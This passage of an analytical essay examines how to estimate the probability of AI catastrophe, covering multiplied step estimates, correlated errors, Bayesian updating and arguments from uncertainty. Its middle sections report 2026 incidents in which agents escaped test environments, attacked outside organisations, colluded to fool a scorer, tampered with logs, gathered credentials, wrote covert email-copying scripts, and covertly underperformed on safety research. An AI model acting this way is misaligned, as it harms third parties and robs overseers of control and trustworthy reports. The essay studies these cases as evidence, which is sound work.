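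**Failing to revise.** The usual example is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician who forecasts elections. He described six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to under 2%. NECSI's *A Lesson in the Errors of Statistical Thinking*, a critique from a research institute for complex systems, objects that Silver treated the stages as independent, like six tosses of a coin. Trump won the nomination, which alone doesn't refute the forecast, because things with a 2% chance do happen. But if each of the 17 main candidates had faced six coin tosses, their chances would have added up to only about 27%, although one of them had to win.

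Suppose instead that Silver had thought Trump equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing any stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. The chance of passing the first stage would still be 50%. But a candidate who passes it is probably strong, so the chance of passing the next stage rises to 82%, then to 89%, and then to about 90% for each of the rest. Multiplying these chances gives 27%, about 17 times the coin-toss answer, even though Silver would have started out just as unsure about each stage.

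Bentham's Bulldog answered this objection in his review. He says he explicitly assumes the earlier protections have failed when he estimates each later one. He also thinks his case differs from Silver's, because if Trump had passed three stages, he would very likely have passed the others, whereas a superintelligence that nobody had managed to align might still be unable to kill everyone. People also often make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely, and multiplying the probabilities corrects this.

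This is a fair defence of the method, but Harms replies that the review doesn't always assume the earlier failures it means to assume. One reason it gives for expecting researchers to find better alignment methods is that developers can shape an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour they want. But that row of the table applies only if ordinary training, which relies on reinforcement learning, has already failed, so the review uses the same reason to raise the odds of survival twice.

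Harms would replace the five steps with two questions: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether it turns out fine if they do. The last four of Bentham's Bulldog's numbers multiply to 2.9%, so he is in effect 97% sure that a superintelligence would turn out fine. Many people who accept his separate numbers would probably give a lower probability if asked that question directly. The two-question version is also easier to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about the second question. But people can answer a single broad question from a general mood of hope or dread, which splitting it up was supposed to prevent.

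**Overlooking other routes.** A product of steps gives the probability of one route to catastrophe, so the total probability of catastrophe can't be lower and may be much higher. Harms lists several routes that the five steps leave out or don't handle well. People could use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon. One rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were safe. Humans could also gradually lose their influence by handing over more and more work to AI to stay competitive, without any system attacking them. The five steps also leave out any routes nobody has thought of.

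How much a multiplied estimate leaves out depends on which stages it lists. Bentham's Bulldog estimates misuse separately, at 8%, which is three times the product of his five steps. Carlsmith says he is examining only one kind of danger, AI systems taking power from humans, and he would add a little to his 5% for cases that don't quite fit his six claims. That addition may well be small, because most ways for AI systems to take power would probably involve most of those claims. The addition for AI catastrophe in general can be small only if misuse and gradual loss of influence are also very unlikely.

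**Choosing middling numbers.** Bentham's Bulldog wrote that taking an outside view of each step, meaning a view based on general experience rather than the details, leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. Harms shows where this leads by splitting survival into steps instead. For humanity to survive superintelligence over the next hundred years, it has to survive it in each one of them. Somebody who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think 99% a reasonable figure for getting through that year. But

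1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so this person has made catastrophe more likely than not, without a single argument that AI is dangerous. To get 2.6% over the century, they would have to give each year a 99.97% chance of survival. The difference between 99% and 99.97% looks trivial, but here it separates probable doom from probable safety.

The fourth row of Bentham's Bulldog's table can be split into stages in the same way. Harms points out that for people to catch a dangerous AI and ban it, the AI has to do something frightening, people have to notice, enough of them have to unite against it, they have to win, and the ban has to last. At 80% each, these five conditions have a 33% chance of all being met, rather than the table's 60%. Using 33% raises the estimate from 2.6% to 4.4%. Harms is deliberately using Bentham's Bulldog's own method to argue against him, and his list deserves the same suspicion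 as the original, because a government frightened enough to unite with others against an AI is presumably also more likely to keep the ban.

Whichever outcome someone splits into steps tends to look unlikely. They can check for this by splitting both catastrophe and survival into steps, since the two probabilities should add up to 100%. If the steps to catastrophe multiply to 3% and the steps to survival multiply to 30%, the total is only 33%, so at least some of the numbers must be too low.

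### When the steps share an error

Another weakness of the multiplication is that the errors in the numbers may be correlated, even if every number is a person's honest best guess.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, so the best guess for each is 30%. If the two chances are independent, there are four equally likely cases, in which the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 5% or 25%. The average is 9%, which equals 30% × 30%, so uncertainty about the steps makes no difference. But if both chances are high together or low together, only the 1% and 25% cases remain, and the average is 13%. If one is always high when the other is low, the average is 5%.

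Bentham's Bulldog's numbers could easily be wrong for the same reason. Ordinary training, many of the better methods, and catching a dangerous system early all depend on people being able to tell from an AI system's behaviour during development how it will behave once it is much more capable. If they can't, these three reasons for hope are all weaker than he thinks.

Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance to his numbers being right. The reader gives the other 20% to a pessimistic alternative in which every protection has a 90% chance of failing, so that catastrophe has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Then

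0.8 × 2.6% + 0.2 × 59% ≈ 14%

This is the same weighted average as for any other risk model, with 80% reliability and a fallback estimate of 59%. The pessimistic fallback accounts for nearly 12 of the 14 percentage points.

Now suppose the reader has the same doubts about each protection but treats them as independent. Each chance of failure is then 80% of Bentham's Bulldog's number plus 20% of 90%, which gives 90%, 42%, 42%, 50% and 82%. These multiply to 6.5%. The difference between this and the earlier 14% comes entirely from the errors happening together.

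If somebody has built superintelligence, and both ordinary training and the better methods have failed to make it safe, the reader should raise the probability of the pessimistic alternative from 20% to 69%, because the pessimist expected this outcome much more strongly than Bentham's Bulldog did. The chance that people also fail to catch the system early is then about 75%, rather than the 40% in the table. A person who keeps 40% is still relying on a view of AI that these failures have largely discredited.

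The 14% depends heavily on the choice of alternative. A fair reader would also allow for the possibility that Bentham's Bulldog was too pessimistic. If the reader gives 10% to the pessimistic alternative and 10% to an optimistic one in which each protection has only a 10% chance of failing, the result is about 8%. That is still about three times his estimate, because the risk can be at most 2.6 percentage points lower than he thinks, but it can be higher by many times that amount.

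Connections between steps can also make catastrophe less likely. For example, if ordinary training failed badly, AI systems might misbehave so openly that people would catch them sooner. A person who believes this should lower their estimate of the chance that the fourth protection fails. But they would need a reason like this for each pair of steps, whereas a single mistaken assumption about how AI works can affect every step at once.

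### Whether uncertainty lowers the risk

In 2022 a health economist argued that uncertainty about the steps leading to AI catastrophe makes it much less likely than people think. The economist was entering a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The Fund had put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if someone develops AI that can match humans in every area.

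The economist adapted Carlsmith's six claims into a survey for readers of three websites popular with people who worry about AI. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Combining the answers to each question into one typical number and multiplying those numbers gave an estimate of 18.7%.

A computer then created 5,000 imaginary respondents, taking the answer to each question from a real respondent picked at random. An imaginary respondent might therefore combine one person's view of the incentives to build AI with another's view of how hard alignment is. Multiplying the six answers gave an estimate for each imaginary respondent. About half of the estimates were below 3%, and the economist's central figure for all of them was 1.6%. The essay concluded that the real risk is almost ten times lower than most experts believe.

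When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several stages, one low probability makes the product low, and no high one can make up for it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. For example, four probabilities of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth of 100% doesn't change the result. So when people disagree about each stage, many of their final estimates are very small and a few are large.

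But it doesn't follow that catastrophe is unlikely. Imagine two bags of 100 balls, one with 1 red ball and the other with 49. If you pick a bag at random and draw a ball, the chance of red is 25%, the arithmetic mean (ordinary average) of 1% and 49%. Their geometric mean, the square root of 1% × 49%, is only 7%, which understates the chance of red. The median can also be too low. With two bags like the first and one like the second, the median is 1%, but the chance of red is 17%.

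If the estimates are the chances of catastrophe in different situations that a person might be in, the overall chance of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean. The other averages describe a typical situation, where the chance is low because most of the imaginary respondents gave low estimates. But the few high estimates contribute most of the risk. About 7.6% of the estimates were above 35%, and those alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall chance, which is already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 estimates was a little under 10%.

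The economist's central figure was a geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability. This method gives 9% for the bags with one and 49 red balls, but 91% for bags with 51 and 99, where the chance of red is 75%. When the numbers are on the same side of 50%, it tends to push their average further from 50%, which explains much of the apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The typical answers to the six questions averaged about 76%, so averaging this way before multiplying tended to raise them. The products were mostly far below 50%, so averaging them this way lowered the final figure. With arithmetic means, the result is just under 10% whether one averages before or after multiplying, so the uncertainty hasn't lowered the risk at all.

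A geometric mean of odds can be a good way to combine the final estimates of forecasters who each have separate evidence, for the same reason that pushing their average away from 50% can help. But the imaginary respondents had no evidence of their own. The central figure was also sensitive to a few unusual answers, rising from 1.6% to about 7% when the economist left out the most extreme ones.

Mixing different people's answers also removed the correlation between each person's answers. Respondents who gave a high number for one step tended to give high numbers for others. When the economist multiplied each real respondent's six answers, the arithmetic mean of the products was about 17%, compared with just under 10% for the imaginary respondents. Some of the gap comes from skipped questions, and the rest comes from the correlation. If pessimists are right about several steps for the same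 reason, 17% is the better figure, but if they give high numbers to everything because they are gloomy, mixing the answers may have removed a bias.

The essay is more convincing about why the spread of estimates matters. A homeowner who thinks there is a 10% chance of an electrical fire might buy insurance. If they learn that houses wired by one local electrician often catch fire and other houses rarely do, they should find out who wired theirs before spending any money, even though the chance is still 10% until they find out. In the simulation, one of the answers that best separated low estimates from high ones was how likely it was that an AI system that had begun to seek power could go on to disempower all of humanity. Self-described experts thought this about 75% likely, while the other respondents gave it roughly even odds. Evidence about whether people could contain such a system would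 therefore change these estimates more than evidence about most of the other steps.

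## What the behaviour of AI systems in use can change

Someone who can't decide between two risk models holds an estimate between the two that they give, and should move it toward whichever model the evidence favours. AI systems now do enough work on their own that their behaviour provides some evidence, although people disagree about whether it is relevant to superintelligence at all.

### How evidence moves a moderate estimate

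Take a pessimistic risk model like Yudkowsky and Soares's, in which training gives AI systems drives that only partly match what developers want, and suppose it puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, defend a more optimistic view. They expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing the problems that appear. Suppose a risk model of this kind gives 2%. A person who gives the two models equal weight then has an estimate of

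0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 2% = 31%

Evidence changes the weights, and the size of the change depends on how likely each model made the observation beforehand. Suppose the pessimistic model gave a 60% chance that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) would attack an outside company by the end of 2026, and the optimistic model gave 20%. If it happens, the odds between the models go from one to one to three to one, so the weights become 75% and 25%:

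0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 2% = 45.5%

An observation three times as likely under the optimistic model as under the other shifts weight toward the optimistic model and lowers the estimate from 31% to 16.5%. Even an alarming observation leaves the estimate unchanged if it is equally likely under both models.

A year without an attack would also have changed the estimate. The chance of no attack was 40% under the pessimistic model and 80% under the optimistic one, so its absence in 2026 would have lowered the estimate to about 21%. Before the year began, this person thought an attack 40% likely overall, so their expected estimate afterwards was 40% of 45.5% plus 60% of 21.3%, which is 31%, the same as their starting estimate. Someone who expects the evidence to raise their estimate on average should already have raised it.

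Evidence for the pessimistic model can raise this person's estimate to at most 60%, because that is the estimate they would hold if they were certain the model was right. To reach Yudkowsky's 95%, they would need a risk model that gives at least 95%.

### Agents outside their authorised scope

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents left their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments were involved. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together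 for days to get the automatic scorer to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. This effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to fool.

The agents' lack of malice is not much evidence for the optimistic model, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else, without hating anyone. Fortune (2026) wrote early on that the agents were just completing a task, and OpenAI had said that they weren't acting with malicious intent. By late August, however, OpenAI had concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

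Some details fit the pessimistic model better than the optimistic one. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. A pessimist would expect this, because access helps with almost any goal. Other details make the incident less surprising to an optimist. The agents had fewer safeguards than the systems OpenAI sells. OpenAI's systems had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

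Cheating is also an old problem. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a system getting a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. In a 1998 experiment, cited by a commenter on a forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew this history could have predicted more cheating without sharing Yudkowsky's theory. The scale and the cooperation were harder to predict, so 60% under the pessimistic model and 20% under the optimistic one seem fair, though an optimist could argue for 40%.

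Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude systems had attacked real organisations in four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that these systems, too, were taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a set-up mistake. One system stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode. Another, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it wasn't. When Anthropic re-ran that episode with stronger signs, the system still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

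After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic's was much less surprising under either model, so it would be a mistake to triple the odds separately for each, which would take the estimate from 31% to about 54%. Both companies train agents in similar ways and gave them hard hacking tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that training tasks which reward cheating were partly to blame.

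It is harder to tell which view later reports support. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its systems resist malicious instructions. The case fits both the pessimist's view that training will have side effects like this and the optimist's view that developers will find them before they do harm.

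### What the developers' assessments add

The same reports also contain some evidence for the optimistic model. In the four Claude incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to hide what they had done. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The probability of these findings was perhaps 90% under the optimistic model and perhaps 60% under the pessimistic one, since a system can be dangerous while doing only what it was told.

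Newer systems also acted harmfully less often. In a re-creation of the conditions behind the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An optimist should have given an improvement a probability of perhaps 80%, while a pessimist might have given it 50%, because fixing visible faults can leave the underlying drives unchanged. The newer systems acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in the real world.

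Developers' overall ratings are weaker evidence, because a developer would probably rate its own product's risk as low under either model, perhaps 90% of the time if the optimist is right and 80% if the pessimist is. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside review helps only a little. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review, though it made no redactions.

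A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence too. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning that its systems might behave this badly. According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, an incident from April went undetected for about three months, until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. OpenAI had kept quiet about agents that wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 of their posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI has since promised to disclose such behaviour, and it released six reports from the previous six months with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. If it keeps that promise, a lack of reported incidents will be stronger evidence than it has been.

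Tests by outsiders avoid some of these problems. The security company Gray Swan measured how often systems from several developers cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The spread suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, unless the systems with the lowest rates have only learned to recognise a test.

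OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the system that cheated least, matched coding tasks under two descriptions. It completed about 16% of the required items when told the work would make AI more capable, but only about 10% when told the work was safety research. Its written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do worse. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Soares, who takes this as a sign that developers have no idea what is going on inside their systems. He also quotes Williams at OpenAI, who thinks the system may find the tasks suspicious and not want to refuse openly. Few people in either camp would have expected the result, so its probability might have been 20% under the pessimistic model and 10% under the optimistic one.

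The table shows what an estimate of 31% would become after each observation alone. The probabilities are rough judgments made with hindsight.

| Observation | Chance under the pessimistic model | Chance under the optimistic model | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack outside organisations during tests | 60% | 20% | 45.5% |
| Claude systems show no goals beyond their tasks | 60% | 90% | 25.2% |
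| Newer Claude systems do less harm in re-creations | 50% | 80% | 24.3% |
| Anthropic rates catastrophic risk as low | 80% | 90% | 29.3% |
| Astra does worse on safety research | 20% | 10% | 40.7% |

Multiplying the first four ratios gives odds of about 1.1 to one for the pessimistic model and an estimate of 32.5%. Adding the Astra result raises the estimate to 42%. An optimist who leaves Astra out and thinks the attacks were 40% likely under the optimistic model gets about 23%. All three calculations overstate the strength of the evidence, because the observations aren't fully independent and three of them are a single company's findings about its own products. Even so, the estimates stay moderate, and someone who moved from 31% to near zero or near certainty because of the events of 2026 would be overreacting.

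### The charge that the case for doom can't be refuted

Barnett and colleagues think that Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their theory from evidence of this kind. The theory is about what today's training methods produce, so the critics argue that it should predict something about today's systems and is otherwise "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

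Yudkowsky and Soares answer that language models are a noisy source of evidence, because developers repeatedly trained them until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison everyone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the coworker wasn't trained to seem generous.

The more important reply is that good behaviour from a weak AI system is little evidence of how a strong one will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, on the first try.

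Defenders of the theory can add that an end point is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. However, physicists know this because they have observed many atoms decay, and there is no such record for superintelligence. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it should appear in the sky next month, so others can check the forecast before the impact.

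Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is sharp. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a period in a similar position, during which people can still notice and fix problems. The agents of July 2026 were perhaps entering that position, since they could break into a company but couldn't stop OpenAI from shutting them down. If this period lasts for years, it will provide much better evidence than chatbots did.

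Suppose, though, that Yudkowsky and Soares are right and present behaviour is no evidence about superintelligence. Good behaviour is then equally likely under both risk models, say 95%, so bad behaviour must also be equally likely, at 5%. A person at 31% would have to stay there after a break-in as well as after a year without one. Pessimists who use this reply therefore can't cite the Hugging Face incident as support, and their estimate rests on an untested argument, for which a 10% to 50% chance of failure is reasonable.

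Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence for their theory. In an online appendix to their book, they list six kinds, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, and write that the cases "look just like" what the theory predicts. If bad behaviour supports the theory, good behaviour has to count against it at least a little.

Good and bad behaviour don't have to count equally as evidence. Suppose the pessimistic model gives a 95% chance of good behaviour in some test and the optimistic model gives 99%. Bad behaviour is then five times as likely under the pessimistic model, while good behaviour is only about 4% less likely, so it would take about 39 independent good results to cancel one bad one. Ordinary conversations are far from independent, because the same training produced all of them. A pessimist can therefore reasonably give more weight to one break-in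 than to a million polite answers, but must still give the polite answers some weight.

### The same test for optimists

Barnett and colleagues count everyday good behaviour as evidence for their view, but dismiss the six kinds of bad behaviour as rare, and as human rather than alien. People have lied, stolen and killed for many reasons, so almost any harmful act by an AI system will resemble something a person has done. This makes their theory of "human drives" as hard to refute as the one they criticise. The theory isn't very reassuring either, since a system with ordinary human selfishness and far more than human ability could be dangerous.

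The rarity of incidents is a better argument, but it depends on how often a system has the opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs involved in the first three Claude incidents, or roughly one in 23,000. Yet Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of the re-creations. The overall rate seems to be low more because the systems seldom met such situations than because they behaved well in them.

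Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that because developers can change the behaviour of today's systems, they will probably be able to change that of later ones, and that people could then use some copies to defend themselves against others. This argument is reasonable, but an optimist who makes it should also count present failures. In July, OpenAI's agents adopted goals from one another, which is a bad sign for a plan that relies on some AI systems to restrain others.

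Optimists can also explain away each failure as a mistake in the set-up. Anthropic did something like this in July, when it called its incidents closer to operational failures because the systems had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that reading in September, after finding that the systems' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in one. The set-up was also faulty, so the first explanation had some basis. But an optimist who blames every failure on the set-up can't count the successes as evidence of good training.

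The disagreement over Astra could still be a fair test of the two explanations. If Williams is right, the gap should shrink when safety tasks no longer look suspicious, and his explanation loses support if the gap stays just as large. He and Soares could both say now how likely they think it is that the gap will stay that large.

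## The claim that uncertainty favours safety

The behaviour of current AI systems justifies only moderate changes to an estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so people who follow the evidence can still be very unsure how AI will turn out. Some treat that uncertainty as a reason for calm. They argue that if nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do, a forecast of extinction is just one guess among many and is probably wrong.

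### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made this argument in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. His main example is the printing press. In its early years, nobody really knew what it would change. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody foresaw the effects of fire either, and Cowen imagines a cautious ancestor objecting that everything would burn. He thinks humanity was right to go ahead with both.

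Cowen infers that nobody, including Yudkowsky and OpenAI's Sam Altman, can predict what AI will do beyond the short term. He therefore doesn't want to argue with pessimists on their own terms. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. On this view, extinction is a distant possibility, as is any other future a person might imagine.

Cowen also suggests why arguments for doom persuade people. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so someone reasoning about the future from scratch can easily describe how everything ends but struggles to describe how it holds together. The longer they reason, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not the danger is real. If Cowen is right, finding an argument for doom convincing is weak evidence that it is sound, and people should treat such arguments as less reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his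 *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, says he almost never hears pessimists reason this way. As he sees it, their main claim is that anything much more intelligent than people will take control by default.

The rest of Cowen's post is about what to do rather than how likely extinction is. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because American dominance and the long technological calm are ending anyway. He doubts that countries could agree to slow down, and he would rather have America lead than China. He also thinks AI could help with other existential risks, and he has funded some work on alignment.

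All of this could be true even if the risk were large. Mowshowitz imagines, without endorsing the numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. America should perhaps go ahead in that case, but the risk would still be 50%. He also says that if everyone had to board the plane eventually, he would spend the time until then working on its safety.

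### Three ways to get a low number from ignorance

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy in his title is to conclude that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Cowen didn't quite say that, but Alexander complains that "distant possibility" could mean 33%, Alexander's own estimate, or 1%, and that the phrase lets Cowen dismiss the risk without committing to a number. Cowen does seem to have a low number in mind. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has "never been convinced" that AI will rise up and destroy the world.

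Alexander tests the argument by imagining that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what would happen, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship was harmless. He then looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument, trying a low base rate, a large number of possible outcomes, and a burden of proof. Each is in effect a reason for a low fallback estimate, f, because f is the probability a person would give to catastrophe after giving up on the arguments for it.

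A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Very few things could kill all of humanity, so without a strong argument about AI in particular, f should equal the base rate and be close to zero. This reasoning is sensible when there is an obvious set of similar cases, called a reference class. Alexander objects that AI has at least two. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed everybody, which suggests a chance near 0%. But he says that a species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and that the newer species wiped out the older one every time, which suggests a chance near 100%.

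These records are too short to support either extreme. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of times something happened, adds two to the number of times it could have, and divides the first by the second. This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for a hundred inventions without an extinction, and 13/14, or about 93%, for twelve extinctions among twelve human ancestors. The ancestor record is also more doubtful, because a species can disappear by evolving into its successor, and none of those species designed the one that followed. But giving the ancestors a weight of only 10%, and the inventions 90%, still produces a fallback estimate of about 10%.

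Alexander calls trading base rates like this "reference class tennis". Choosing between the two reference classes requires an argument about which one AI resembles, and Cowen doesn't provide it. The answer presumably depends on whether AI systems will stay tools, like the printing press, or will pursue goals of their own.

The appeal to many outcomes is weaker because it treats them all as equally likely. By that reasoning, if extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, f would be 1%. The aliens might be peaceful scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, or they might be long dead. Anybody who wanted a lower chance of their killing everyone could think of more harmless stories. The stories also differ in how specific they are. One of Alexander's has the aliens handing out gingerbread cookies for religious reasons once every 555 galactic years, which should count for less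 than their wanting to study us. Counting futures equally can also support pessimism. Mowshowitz thinks most possible arrangements of the universe contain nothing people value, so for him such a count favours doom.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of frontier AI. If so, there is no total from which to calculate the probability of catastrophe, which would discredit an estimate of 1% as much as one of 50%.

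Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but catastrophe could happen in many different ways. Twenty mutually exclusive routes to it with a 1% chance each would add up to 20%. A broad outcome can also be easier to predict than its details. Mowshowitz suggests that an observer of the first fires could have guessed that humans would come to dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals valued, without foreseeing anything else about history.

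The remaining argument concerns the burden of proof. According to the episode description Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case. If this means that an unproven danger gets a probability of zero, then f is zero. Alexander compares this to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors found no studies on whether the new virus could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

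A burden of proof is a rule about what to do. A jury that thinks a defendant is 60% likely to be guilty has to acquit him, but the jurors do not have to believe he is innocent. Similarly, someone can reasonably ask for more proof before agreeing to a law against building AI and still think the danger is considerable.

### How far doubt lowers a high estimate

Suppose a risk model like Yudkowsky's gives a 95% chance of catastrophe. The table shows how a person's estimate changes as they lose confidence in that model.

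| Reliability of the argument for doom | f = 0.1% | f = 10% | f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% | 52.5% | 72.5% |
| 10% | 9.6% | 18.5% | 54.5% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10.9% | 50.5% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |

As with any risk model, doubt only pulls the estimate towards f, so it can't produce a low number unless f is low. Even if f is 0.1%, somebody who gives the argument for doom a 10% chance of being sound ends up at nearly 10%, and to get down to 1% they have to be about 99% sure that the argument is wrong. Cowen might well be that sure, given his low opinion of long arguments about the future. But being 99% sure that a particular theory is false is a definite opinion, so it's odd to call it agnosticism.

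A commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that if everyone became radically uncertain about AI, pessimists such as Yudkowsky would have to become more hopeful and optimists more worried.

Very low estimates can still be reasonable. If someone has an f of 0.1% and an argument for safety that is 90% reliable, the floor is only 0.01%, so model uncertainty gives no reason to object to an estimate that low. But f must still allow for the possibility that Yudkowsky is right. If his risk model gives 95%, an f of 0.1% implies at most a one in 950 chance that his model is sound, even after hard-wired guardrails have turned out not to work, and that much confidence requires strong reasons.

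### Reasons for a low fallback estimate

Human extinction is very hard to cause because most disasters leave survivors. An AI system that killed billions of people would still have to find everyone on remote islands and in submarines. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI causes a disaster big enough to threaten civilisation, and that 1% of such disasters end in extinction. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.1%.

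But catastrophe also includes permanent loss of control, which is less demanding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how bad a disaster is at the time from what it does to humanity's future, and points out that people could permanently lose meaningful control through gradual changes in their institutions, without any disaster. If D is the disaster and E is extinction or permanent loss of control, then

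P(E) = P(E and D) + P(E and not D)

The difficulty of killing everybody keeps only part of this sum small. If the part involving a disaster is 0.1% and the chance of gradually losing control is 2%, the total is 2.1%. The difficulty is therefore a good defence of a low estimate for extinction alone, but a much weaker one for the broader outcome.

Another reason is that nothing has ever driven humans extinct. The hundred inventions support an f of about 1%. Adding thousands more, such as the zip and the stapler, would lower that number, but they have even less in common with superintelligence. A better record is human survival over roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, which Laplace's rule turns into an extinction risk of about 0.03% per century. This is good evidence about volcanoes and asteroids, which were around the whole time, but it provides little evidence about a danger that was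 not.

From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues against the idea that doubt always leaves at least a 1% or 5% chance of disaster. In large systems, probabilities are often extremely close to 0 or 1. For example, a long run of heads in coin tosses is extremely unlikely, and the chance that a large random network contains a route visiting every point exactly once jumps from almost zero to almost one as the number of connections passes a threshold. The essay adds that every scientific and industrial revolution so far has run into diminishing returns long before producing anything like superintelligence.

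The mathematics is right, but it allows probabilities near 1 as easily as near 0. To benefit from it, an optimist has to know which side of the threshold AI is on, and someone who is 99% sure that it's on the safe side must still allow a 1% chance that it's on the other. The essay calls a similar objection "metaphysical" and replies that a historical pattern should stand until there is evidence against it. That is fair for coins, which people have tossed many times, but there have been far fewer revolutions, and none was an attempt to automate research itself.

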